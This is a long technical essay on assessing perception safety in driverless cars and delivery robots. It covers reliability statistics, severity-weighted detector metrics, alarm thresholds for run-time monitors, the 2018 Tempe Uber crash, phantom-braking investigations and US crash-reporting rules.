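Teams can also count events that are more frequent than injuries and seem to lead to them. Two common measures are time to collision, which is how long until two road users collide if they stay on their current courses, and time to closest encounter, which also covers people who narrowly miss each other. A team might define a near miss as a time to collision of less than one second.

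If one near miss in 10,000 ended in a death, a rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour would correspond to 10⁻⁴ near misses per hour, and 30,000 hours without a near miss would be enough to support the claim. The reduction in testing depends entirely on that ratio. Measuring it for the car would require counting deaths, which is what the team is using near misses to avoid doing, and a ratio from human drivers may not apply. A distracted driver often notices a pedestrian late and brakes hard, which produces many near misses for each collision. A car whose detector never recognizes people in yellow would not brake for them, so it could have fewer near misses for each collision.

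A car's own log can even miss these events. If the car calculates time to collision from its detector's list of people, someone the detector missed does not appear in the log, however closely the car passed. The team needs a second source, such as human labels on the recorded video or a laser scanner that doesn't depend on the camera. Near misses are still useful for finding new scenarios and for noticing when a machine is getting worse, neither of which requires the ratio.

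### Combining earlier evidence with test hours

The 3/λ rule leaves out what the team already knows about the machine from reviews, scenario results and experience with similar machines. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. The result is a direct statement about the failure rate, such as "the rate is below 10⁻⁸ with a probability of 95%". The 95% in the 3/λ rule instead means that a machine with a failure rate at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test.

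Nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, yet these probabilities affect the result when there are few or no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assuming them risks dangerously unsound reasoning. It proposes *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports. An example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) is "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

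Suppose that the assessor has a confidence *θ* that the rate is at most *ε*, and wants to claim a rate of at most the larger value λ. In the worst case, a good machine has a rate of exactly *ε*, and a bad one has a rate just above λ, where a clean run is most likely to deceive. After *T* hours without a failure, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda T}}$$

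For the example car, let λ be 10⁻⁸ and *ε* be 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible level. At this severity, almost all of the confidence must come from earlier evidence. The table shows that an assessor who starts at 90% confidence still needs 83 million hours of testing, while one who starts at 94% has nearly reached the goal before testing begins.

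The assessor should therefore scrutinise the prior as closely as the test. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing it on independent test results, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems, and eliciting it from experts through a recognised interview method. Such a method makes the judgement transparent but does not ensure that it is correct, and experts disagree widely even about severity. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice, so simulation results used to justify the 90% cannot also count as test hours.

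A company can make a more modest claim by releasing its machines in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that limits each claim to the next period of operation, so that a small fleet gathers the evidence for a larger one. Suppose a company has shown a lethal failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and its next stage is 100 cars driving ten hours a day for a month. The cars will drive 30,000 hours in total, with at most a 3% chance of a lethal failure. The people on those streets, as well as the company, should have a say in whether 3% is acceptable.

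### How severity changes the score

Developers usually score a detector by its average recall, the share of all people in the test images that it finds. That average does not reflect where the missed people are, so for a lethal failure the score should cover only people whose detection decides whether the car stops. The invented results below are for one detector on one test set, with each person counted once.

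| People counted | Number | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone up to 80 m away | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Everyone within the car's 24 m | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Those within 24 m and in or entering the car's path | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Everyone within the robot's 1.1 m | 50 | 50 | 100% |

People who enter the road just ahead matter most, and the car fails to find 15% of them, three times the share suggested by the average. They are larger in the image than people farther away, but they have often been standing behind a van or bending down between parked cars.

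The robot missed none of the 50 people in its test, but under the zero-failure rule this supports only the claim that its miss rate is below about 6%. A test set that seems large can contain very few of the cases that determine the severity class, so the team should base the set's size on the smallest group it wants to make a claim about.

Precision, the share of reported people who are really there, does not measure nuisance either. Passengers notice how often the car brakes when no one is there. A team can count those events per 100 hours and put the ones with a vehicle close behind in a separate, more severe class.

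### A severity-weighted score on simulated crashes

Some researchers build severity into a single score. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies criticality by severity for each object. Criticality describes how urgently the car needs to know about the object. For vehicles, it depends on measures such as time to collision, and falls from about 1 when a collision is one second away to about 0 at four seconds. Severity comes from injury curves that use speed and, for pedestrians, age. The worst error in a scene then counts 16 times and the next worst four times, so that one dangerous miss outweighs many harmless successes.

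The test of the score used 159 simulated scenarios from a public dataset, totaling 4,995 frames. Each scenario ended in a crash between two vehicles. A statistical model of a laser sensor replaced a trained detector and missed objects with a probability that depended on distance.

| Measure | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| Severity-weighted score for objects | 0.697 | 0.019 |

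In one scenario, the sensor model missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames the weighted score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while an ordinary score that combines precision and recall stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

The experiment shows that an ordinary score can stay high while the car heads for a crash, but it provides little evidence that the new score predicts harm. A score that includes time to collision must fall when a collision with the missed object is near. Gamerdinger and colleagues also chose only scenarios that ended in a crash, so the average of 0.697 does not describe normal driving. That value is "good" on their scale, but the safety metric from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first presented in 2020, averaged 0.510 on the same frames, which would be "bad" on that scale.

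Some of the settings would also need changing before a team used the score for the example car. The problems concern pedestrians, so crashes between vehicles would not have exposed them. A collision with a pedestrian reaches the top severity band only if death is at least 50% likely, which on the paper's curve for a 40-year-old happens at 71 km/h. By contrast, a 10% chance of a critical injury is enough for S3. At 30 km/h the same curve gives a 34% chance of death or serious injury, yet the paper treats anything below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian. A pedestrian also has full criticality only within 5 or 6 m, although the car must have detected them by 24 m.

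### Pooling severities

If a team combines all errors in one number, frequent harmless errors can hide rare lethal ones. Giving severe errors more weight reduces the problem, but the team then has to justify the weights, as it does the severity numbers in a robot's planner. Reporting each severity class separately, with its own target, is safer. A detector then fails if it misses too many people within stopping distance, even if it causes few false stops.

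Pooling can also distort a reliability argument, as Salako and Muhammad show for a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. An assessor starts out 90% confident in the monitor and reaches the required 95% after a long run without errors. Then the monitor makes one mistake. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a long enough error-free run restores the 95%. But if the log also records the type of mistake, and the assessor knows nothing about how common each type is, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there however long the monitor then runs without error.

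A good monitor might fail almost exclusively by missing dangers. Such a monitor would almost never raise a false alarm, so a false alarm suggests that the monitor is bad. Recording both types of mistake only as "failure" hides this clue and makes the monitor look better than the evidence allows. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of mistake regains confidence after a finite run. The targets in the example are illustrative, but the remedy of logging missed and false detections separately from the first day takes little effort.

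### Reusing test data after tuning

Test results are evidence of how a model will perform in new situations only if the developers did not use the test situations to improve it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each of which misses 1% of people, and tests them all on the same 1,000 people. If their errors are independent, the versions will miss about ten people each on average, but the luckiest will typically miss about five. The team chooses that version and reports a miss rate of 0.5%, half the true rate.

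The same thing happens when a team repairs a failure and repeats the test. If the car fails one of 3,000 scenarios, and the developers retrain the detector until it passes them all, they have shown only that it handles those 3,000. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 encounters, they need the car to pass 3,000 new scenarios.

For this reason, teams keep a locked test set that developers never see, and replace it once they have acted on its results. Teams should split images by place and date rather than at random, because a random split can put one frame of a video in the training data and the next in the test data, so that the detector is tested on almost the same image it was trained on.

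Each trial must also be a separate encounter. Ten seconds of video at ten images a second contain 100 images but perhaps only one pedestrian. A detector that misses someone in one image is likely to miss them in the next, so 3,000 images showing 30 people are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000.

### Carrying hours over after an update

Test hours are evidence only for the version of the system that drove them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states this as a condition for any reliability claim. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who likewise points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A fleet that gathers hundreds of millions of miles over several years is unlikely to run one version of its software throughout.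 Retraining can also make a detector worse in ways that nobody checks for. For example, a new version might detect road workers in yellow but begin to miss wheelchair users, even as its average recall improves.

Restarting tests from zero after every update would be the strictest policy, but it would discard evidence that is probably still relevant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a compromise. In their example, a car has driven through winter without a failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer in the same city is no more dangerous. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

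That figure is only a rough guide. With no winter evidence, their problem reduces to the formula for *C* above, with scenarios in place of hours. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the formula gives a confidence of 82.7%, but they report 84.4% as the guaranteed minimum. Their model also assumes the car's software doesn't change, and they leave updates to future work, so a company cannot use it to carry hours over from an old detector to a new one.

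An easier check after an update is to replay recorded encounters through both the old and new versions and list every person whom only the new one misses. Someone then judges each miss by its severity. But if the new version would have braked earlier, the people around the car might have moved differently, and the recording cannot show how. The team has to simulate those encounters or drive them again.

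## Setting run-time monitors and alarm thresholds by severity

Testing never finds every case in which a detector will miss a person, and an update can add new misses. Machines therefore have run-time monitors to catch errors during operation. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so the team has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more danger.

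### What monitors watch and what they trigger

| What the monitor watches | When it raises an alarm | Error it could catch in the example car | Error it would probably overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image is too unlike the training images | Any error in dense fog, if the training images had none | A missed road worker in yellow on an ordinary street |
| Model uncertainty | Confidence is low, or separately trained models disagree | A person detected with a confidence of 26% | A person whom all the models miss |
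| Sensor disagreement | The laser scanner finds a solid object where the detector reports nothing | A missed road worker in yellow | A person hidden from both sensors by a van |
| Consistency over time | An object vanishes, jumps or keeps changing class | A person who disappears beside a parked van | A person the detector never reported |
| Physical limits | The machine is too fast for the distance it can see | A planner that keeps its speed past a van | A missed person in plain view |

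A monitor usually judges whether an image is unfamiliar by comparing the network's internal values for it with those from the training images. OpenOOD, a benchmark for such monitors, scores them by how often they rate a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. In its 2023 edition, ASH, one of the better methods, scored about 96% on images that looked quite unlike the training photographs, but only about 78% on new objects that resembled the old ones. A simple check of the network's confidence scored about 85% and 76% on the same two tests. The tests used ordinary photographs rather than street scenes, but the lower scores on similar-looking objects matter for the car, because a road worker in yellow changes only a small part of a familiar image. Also, the model does not necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong.

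A monitor for physical limits needs no learned model. With a reaction time *t* and braking *a*, a vehicle at speed *v* can stop within the distance *d* that it can see if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

If a parked van hides everything more than 12 m ahead, the example car, with *t* = 0.3 s and *a* = 6 m/s², has to slow to 37 km/h.

An alarm can make the machine discard the model's output and use another source, warn a person, slow down, or stop. In cars with drivers, a warning is sometimes a legal duty. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), the American rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), requires the vehicle to detect malfunctions of the braking system and notify the driver, even if the only cause is a blocked sensor. A driverless car has nobody to notify, so its monitor has to trigger one of the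 other actions. If the safety case relies on that action, the monitor needs the integrity level of a checker.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that a monitor gives a probability *p* that the danger is real. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm that timely action would have prevented. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is therefore better when

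$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss by the example car is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. A miss by the office robot is less serious, because a bruise is not much worse than several late parcels. If it is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17.

If the probability of danger is 2% and a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, driving on has an expected loss of 20 units for the car and 0.1 for the robot. Acting on the alarm has an expected loss of 0.98 units for either machine. The car should therefore brake and the robot should carry on, even though the alarm is the same.

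The team has to choose and defend these ratios itself, as with the severity numbers in a robot's planner. It also has to check that the monitor's probabilities are right near the threshold, which is much harder for the car. Confirming a probability of 0.001 to within 20% takes about 96,000 cases to which the monitor gave that value, compared with about 480 at the robot's threshold.

### The safe state decides what a false alarm costs

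A *safe state* is a condition with acceptably low risk that the machine can enter after a fault. For a wheeled robot on a flat floor, this usually means standing still. False alarms then do little harm, as long as the robot doesn't stop in a fire exit or just in front of someone with a walking frame.

A car can also stop, but stopping is not safe everywhere. In a 2018 order on driverless vehicles, Arizona's governor used the term "minimal risk condition" for a reasonably safe state after a failure. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the order, which gives a complete stop as an example. A motorway driver who is travelling at 120 km/h, reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 130 m to stop, and may not have that distance if a car has stopped just beyond a bend. Pulling over is safer but takes longer and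 requires the car to detect what is beside it, possibly with the sensors that triggered the alarm. Even on a slow city street, stalled robotaxis can block other people's way.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its monitor has to hand control to a pilot or a conventional autopilot. A false alarm at cruising altitude might only disable a convenient function, but during landing it gives the crew a sudden extra task. The same monitor may therefore need a different threshold or response in each phase of flight.

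The table applies the threshold rule to some of these differences. The ratios are illustrative.

| Machine and situation | Action | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in an empty office corridor | Stop | 5 | 17% |
| Robot in an empty care-home corridor | Stop | 200 | 0.5% |
| Car, nobody behind | Emergency braking | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Car, another car close behind | Emergency braking | 20 | 4.8% |
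| Car, motorcyclist close behind | Emergency braking | 1 | 50% |

The last row means that when there is a 40% chance of a person ahead, emergency braking and driving on are both bad choices. The designers should give the car a better one, such as gentler braking that starts earlier.

### Rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose that a monitor detects 99% of faults, raises a false alarm in 1% of the decisions that are fine, and watches for a fault that occurs in one of 10,000 decisions. In a million decisions, the numbers are as follows:

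- 100 decisions are faulty, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 decisions are fine, and the monitor raises an alarm for 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about one in 100. The monitor is accurate by most standards, but the fault is so rare that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Under the threshold rule, the car should still act on such an alarm, since 1% is above its 0.1% threshold, while the office robot should ignore it. But at ten images a second, with one decision per image, the car would brake needlessly 360 times an hour. It would also encounter 3.6 dangerous faults an hour, so it should not be on the road, with or without a monitor.

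Rarer faults require a lower false alarm rate to keep the same share of true alarms. In a more realistic case, a car might meet a dangerous fault in one image out of a billion, or about once every 28,000 hours. With the same monitor, about one alarm in ten million would be true, far below the car's threshold. To raise that share to one in 1,000, the team would have to cut false alarms to about one per million images, or one every 28 hours.

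A common remedy for false alarms is to act only if the alarm persists. False alarms in successive images are rarely independent, however. In one of Kaul and colleagues' recordings, a phantom object lasted 19 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore usually won't reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million, as it would if they were independent. The vehicle also keeps moving during the wait. At 50 km/h, it travels 2.8 m while waiting for two more images, and it can travel much farther during a longer wait.

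### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 p.m., a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with one operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

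| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Static or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; car plans to steer around it |
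| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; car withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators for that situation and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

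Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software finally recognised one, the car did nothing for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber explained that it added this feature, called "action suppression", because it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake to avoid the collision only if it could do so within the same two limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

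Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the previous year and a half, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed such braking.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. The next table gives idealised estimates of the effect of different braking from that moment. The last column uses Monfort and Mueller's formula for an average pedestrian.

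| Braking | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h | 31% |
| No one-second wait, but Uber's other limits | 56 km/h | 16% |
| No wait, and build-up at 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h | 2% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 km/h | 0.6% |
| 9 m/s² at once, about what the police judged the car and road capable of | Stops in time | None |

The one-second wait was therefore only part of the problem. Even without it, the limit on how quickly the braking could build up, which also kept the ride smooth, would have left a very dangerous impact. The estimates also show how much Uber gave up by not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, since the risk of death is about 50 times higher at 63 km/h than at 28 km/h.

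Uber had switched off another safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, while Uber's system was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17, the car did not have to stop, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

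The operator, who was the last safeguard, had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time that the car was moving, and looked up one second before the impact. The NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably under the influence of drugs. The NTSB says that briefly suppressing action may make technical sense in an experimental system, but that combining this delay with not braking for mitigation removed layers of protection.

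Uber removed action suppression in stages, checking for false alarms as it shortened the delay. It also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, let the car brake to lessen an impact, kept an object's history when its class changed, and left Volvo's system on. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, where needless braking is easier to avoid and does less harm, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 72 km/h.

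### Phantom braking

Drivers call braking for no visible reason "phantom braking". Three American investigations show how much its consequences vary.

| Vehicles | Reports | Reports with a crash | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 347 | 24 | Still active in November 2026 |

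The Tesla case began in February 2022 and concerned unexpected braking while the car's adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driving system was on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cars typically lost 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that this did not rule out a defect.

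If each report stands for one event, the absence of crashes in 25,900 reports is evidence that fewer than one event in about 8,600 ends in a crash. This is reassuring for cars with drivers, but it doesn't apply to the driverless example car, because Tesla drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

The truck case is more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 13 reports of an alleged injury and one of a death, besides the 24 crashes. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by only 8 km/h. But Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in an American truckers' magazine, reports that some trucks stopped completely in the travel lane. In April 2026, NHTSA asked Daimler for more data in a letter, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), and then extended the deadline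 for some answers to 13 July (NHTSA, 2026).

These counts can't be converted into crash rates, because people are more likely to report a false activation that ended in a crash, and the files do not give the distance driven. But the contrast between 24 crashes in 347 reports and none in 25,900 is large. A plausible explanation is the difference between a vehicle that slows and drives on and one that stops in its lane. Design also matters, as three versions of Daimler's own braking system had similar rates of false activation, while a system from another supplier, Wabco, had far fewer claims on the same truck models.

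Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records complaints from many owners that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them such braking was normal. A monitor's makers may therefore consider its behavior correct when users experience it as a false alarm.

Phantom braking can come from a configuration error as well as from perception that misreads a scene. In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 vehicles because software failed to save a radar setting. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the software assumed the radar sat farther to the left than it did, so vehicles in the left lane could seem to be straight ahead. The article also quotes Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor whose study found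 that driverless cars also stop abruptly for no reason.

Regulators, like engineers, have to balance missed braking against needless braking. The American AEB rule requires cars to brake for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h and for vehicles ahead at up to 145 km/h. It also tests for false activation by having the car drive over a steel plate and, separately, between two parked cars. These tests can catch a system that brakes wrongly in those two situations, but they give little evidence of how often it brakes needlessly in traffic.

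In November 2026 the agency proposed postponing the rule for major carmakers by two years, to September 2031. In early tests, 2025 models had often failed to avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA asks the public for data on false braking and its risks. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The threshold rule would help settle this dispute only with reliable figures for both kinds of mistake, and the agency is still collecting those for false braking.

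### How people respond to false alarms

When a monitor warns a person, its value also depends on whether that person responds. In laboratory experiments that the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If drivers did the same with the monitor whose alarms are true 1% of the time, they would respond to 1% of them, and the monitor would prevent about 1% of the harm despite detecting 99% of dangers. A monitor that detected only 80% of dangers but whose alarms were true 50% of the time would prevent 40%. The 1% response rate is an extrapolation, since the experiments used alarms that were true between 25% and 75% of the time, but drivers would clearly respond less often to alarms that are rarely true.

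People also switch warnings off. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported on 983 cars that owners had brought in for service. Front crash prevention systems were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51%. Lane warnings are often correct, for example when a driver changes lanes without signalling, but drivers can still find them unwelcome if they come often and seem pointless.

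The people who design and run a driverless car can grow tired of false alarms. An engineer who reads complaints about needless braking every day has a strong reason to raise the alarm threshold or add a delay, while the danger the alarm guards against may not occur for years. Teams should therefore treat any change that makes a monitor less sensitive as a change to the safety case, and repeat the scenario tests for the lethal failure the monitor is meant to catch before releasing the change.

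### Slowing before stopping

With only two options, a car has to choose between full speed and an emergency stop. A milder option changes both thresholds. Suppose that slowing the example car from 50 to 30 km/h costs a twentieth of a false emergency stop. It also removes about 90% of the harm if someone is there, since the risk of death in an impact falls from 8.4% to 0.8%. With a miss still at 1,000 times the cost of a false stop, slowing beats driving on when

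$$p > \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 900} \approx 0.006\%$$

Emergency braking beats slowing only when its extra benefit is worth its extra cost:

$$p > \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

| Probability of danger | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.006% | Drive on |
| 0.006% to 0.9% | Slow to 30 km/h |
| Above 0.9% | Emergency braking |

The car now reacts to much weaker signs of danger, but its threshold for braking hard has risen from 0.1% to about 0.9%, so it should make fewer false emergency stops.

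Slowing also gives the monitor more time. A car at 50 km/h cannot stop before reaching an object at the kerb 15 m ahead. At 30 km/h, the monitor has another 0.8 s, or eight more images, to classify the object as a child or a post before the car must brake.

The Tempe crash is a good case for this approach. The classification kept changing for several seconds, which was a sign that the software could not tell what was ahead. If the car had begun to brake gently, at 2 m/s², 3.9 s before the impact, when it was 74 m from the point of impact, it would have reached that point a second later and at 37 km/h, and the woman might have walked clear by then. At 3 m/s² it would have stopped in time. Neither rate requires the extreme manoeuvres that Uber wanted to avoid.

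The Tesla reports also suggest that a moderate, brief slowdown seldom injures anyone, though it has drawn thousands of complaints. A car that slowed at every doubt would hold up traffic and tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. Designers therefore have to consider the effect on the car behind when setting the threshold for slowing, as they do for stopping. To prevent the car from slowing and speeding up repeatedly, they can require the probability of danger to stay low for a few seconds before it accelerates again. Slowing on suspicion doesn't help when a child runs out from behind a van without any earlier sign. For that case the car needs the limit on speed for the distance it can see, as well as brakes that respond at once.

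Slowing down instead of stopping is easier to choose for the robot. At 0.2 m/s, even a hard-fronted robot can hit a shin without exceeding the contact limits for industrial robots, and it still delivers the parcel. In the care home, it can slow to that speed whenever a sensor detects movement nearby and stop only when something is directly in front of it. Residents with walking frames then rarely meet a robot that halts without warning.

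## Checking the classes against incidents in service

The integrity level, the tests and the alarm thresholds all depend on a prediction of how a failure will affect people. Once the machines are in service, the company can compare that prediction with what happens.

### Comparing predicted and actual harm

For each event, the company records the model's error (if it can find one), what the machine did, who was nearby and what happened to them. It then assigns the event to a row of the hazard analysis. Because a severity class describes the harm once the event has happened, the company can check the class by counting events, without knowing the mileage.

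Suppose a team rated false braking with nobody behind as S0, which by the guide value means at most a 10% chance of any injury. The fleet logs 40 such events in its first year, and passengers are hurt in nine of them. If the chance were 10%, nine or more of the 40 events would injure passengers only about 1.5% of the time, so the class is probably too low. The rating assumed that passengers wear seat belts, and the team should first check whether they did.

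Field data can also support a low class. After 29 consecutive events without an injury, the team can say with 95% confidence that the chance of injury is below 10%, provided the events include the kinds of passenger most easily hurt. A team could not lower an S3 class this way, because the car would first have to fail to detect dozens of pedestrians.

If protections such as a checker have worked well in service, that is no reason to lower a class either, because the class describes the harm that would occur without them.

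When a class changes, the team has to revisit the work that depended on it. Suppose the office robot bumps into a visitor, who falls and breaks a hip. If frail visitors turn out to be common there, the collision is S2 rather than S1. The table shows the effects of this change, using the performance-level limits as illustrative test targets and the earlier cost ratios for the alarm.

| | Collision is S1 | Collision is S2 |
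|---|---|---|
| Required performance level | PL b | PL d |
| Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Probability of danger at which the robot stops | 17% | 0.5% |

The old test hours still count, but they now support only a tenth of the claim. Until the team can support the full claim, it can keep the robot out of corridors that visitors use, which would make the old assumption true again.

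### What American companies must report

The main public record of incidents with automated vehicles in the United States comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA issued the present version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from the date of issue. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* still listed it as current in mid-2026. The order applies to the companies it names and covers crashes in which the vehicle's automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

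| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or any impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

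These thresholds are based partly on potential harm. A car that brushes against a pedestrian without hurting them is in the five-day group, while one that does $5,000 of damage to a parked van may be in the monthly group.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash of an automated vehicle. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) defends the longer deadline on the grounds that the agency's own follow-up often began days later and that most companies contact it about notable crashes anyway. It estimates that the paperwork has fallen from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. But companies no longer have to report a light bump from another vehicle that causes $1,000 or less in damage, and a series of such bumps could be the first sign that automated vehicles stop where other drivers don't expect them to.

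The larger omission arises because the definition of a crash requires a physical impact. A company must report a crash that its car helped to cause, even if nothing touched the car, but not a near miss, a stalled car or a blocked ambulance. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) also notes that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data.

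Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from the order's data alone. They may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, though it is often the only field that explains what the car did before and after the impact. They must update a report if they hear of a worse injury, but they don't have to find out whether there was one. The reports can therefore reveal harm that the hazard analysis missed, but they are weak evidence that an event belongs in the harmless class.

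### Waymo's crashes by severity

The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by its own researchers Kusano and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because there were so few of these crashes.

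Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These newer figures have not been peer reviewed. The table gives counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages. Its intervals leave out any uncertainty in the figures for human drivers, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
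|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

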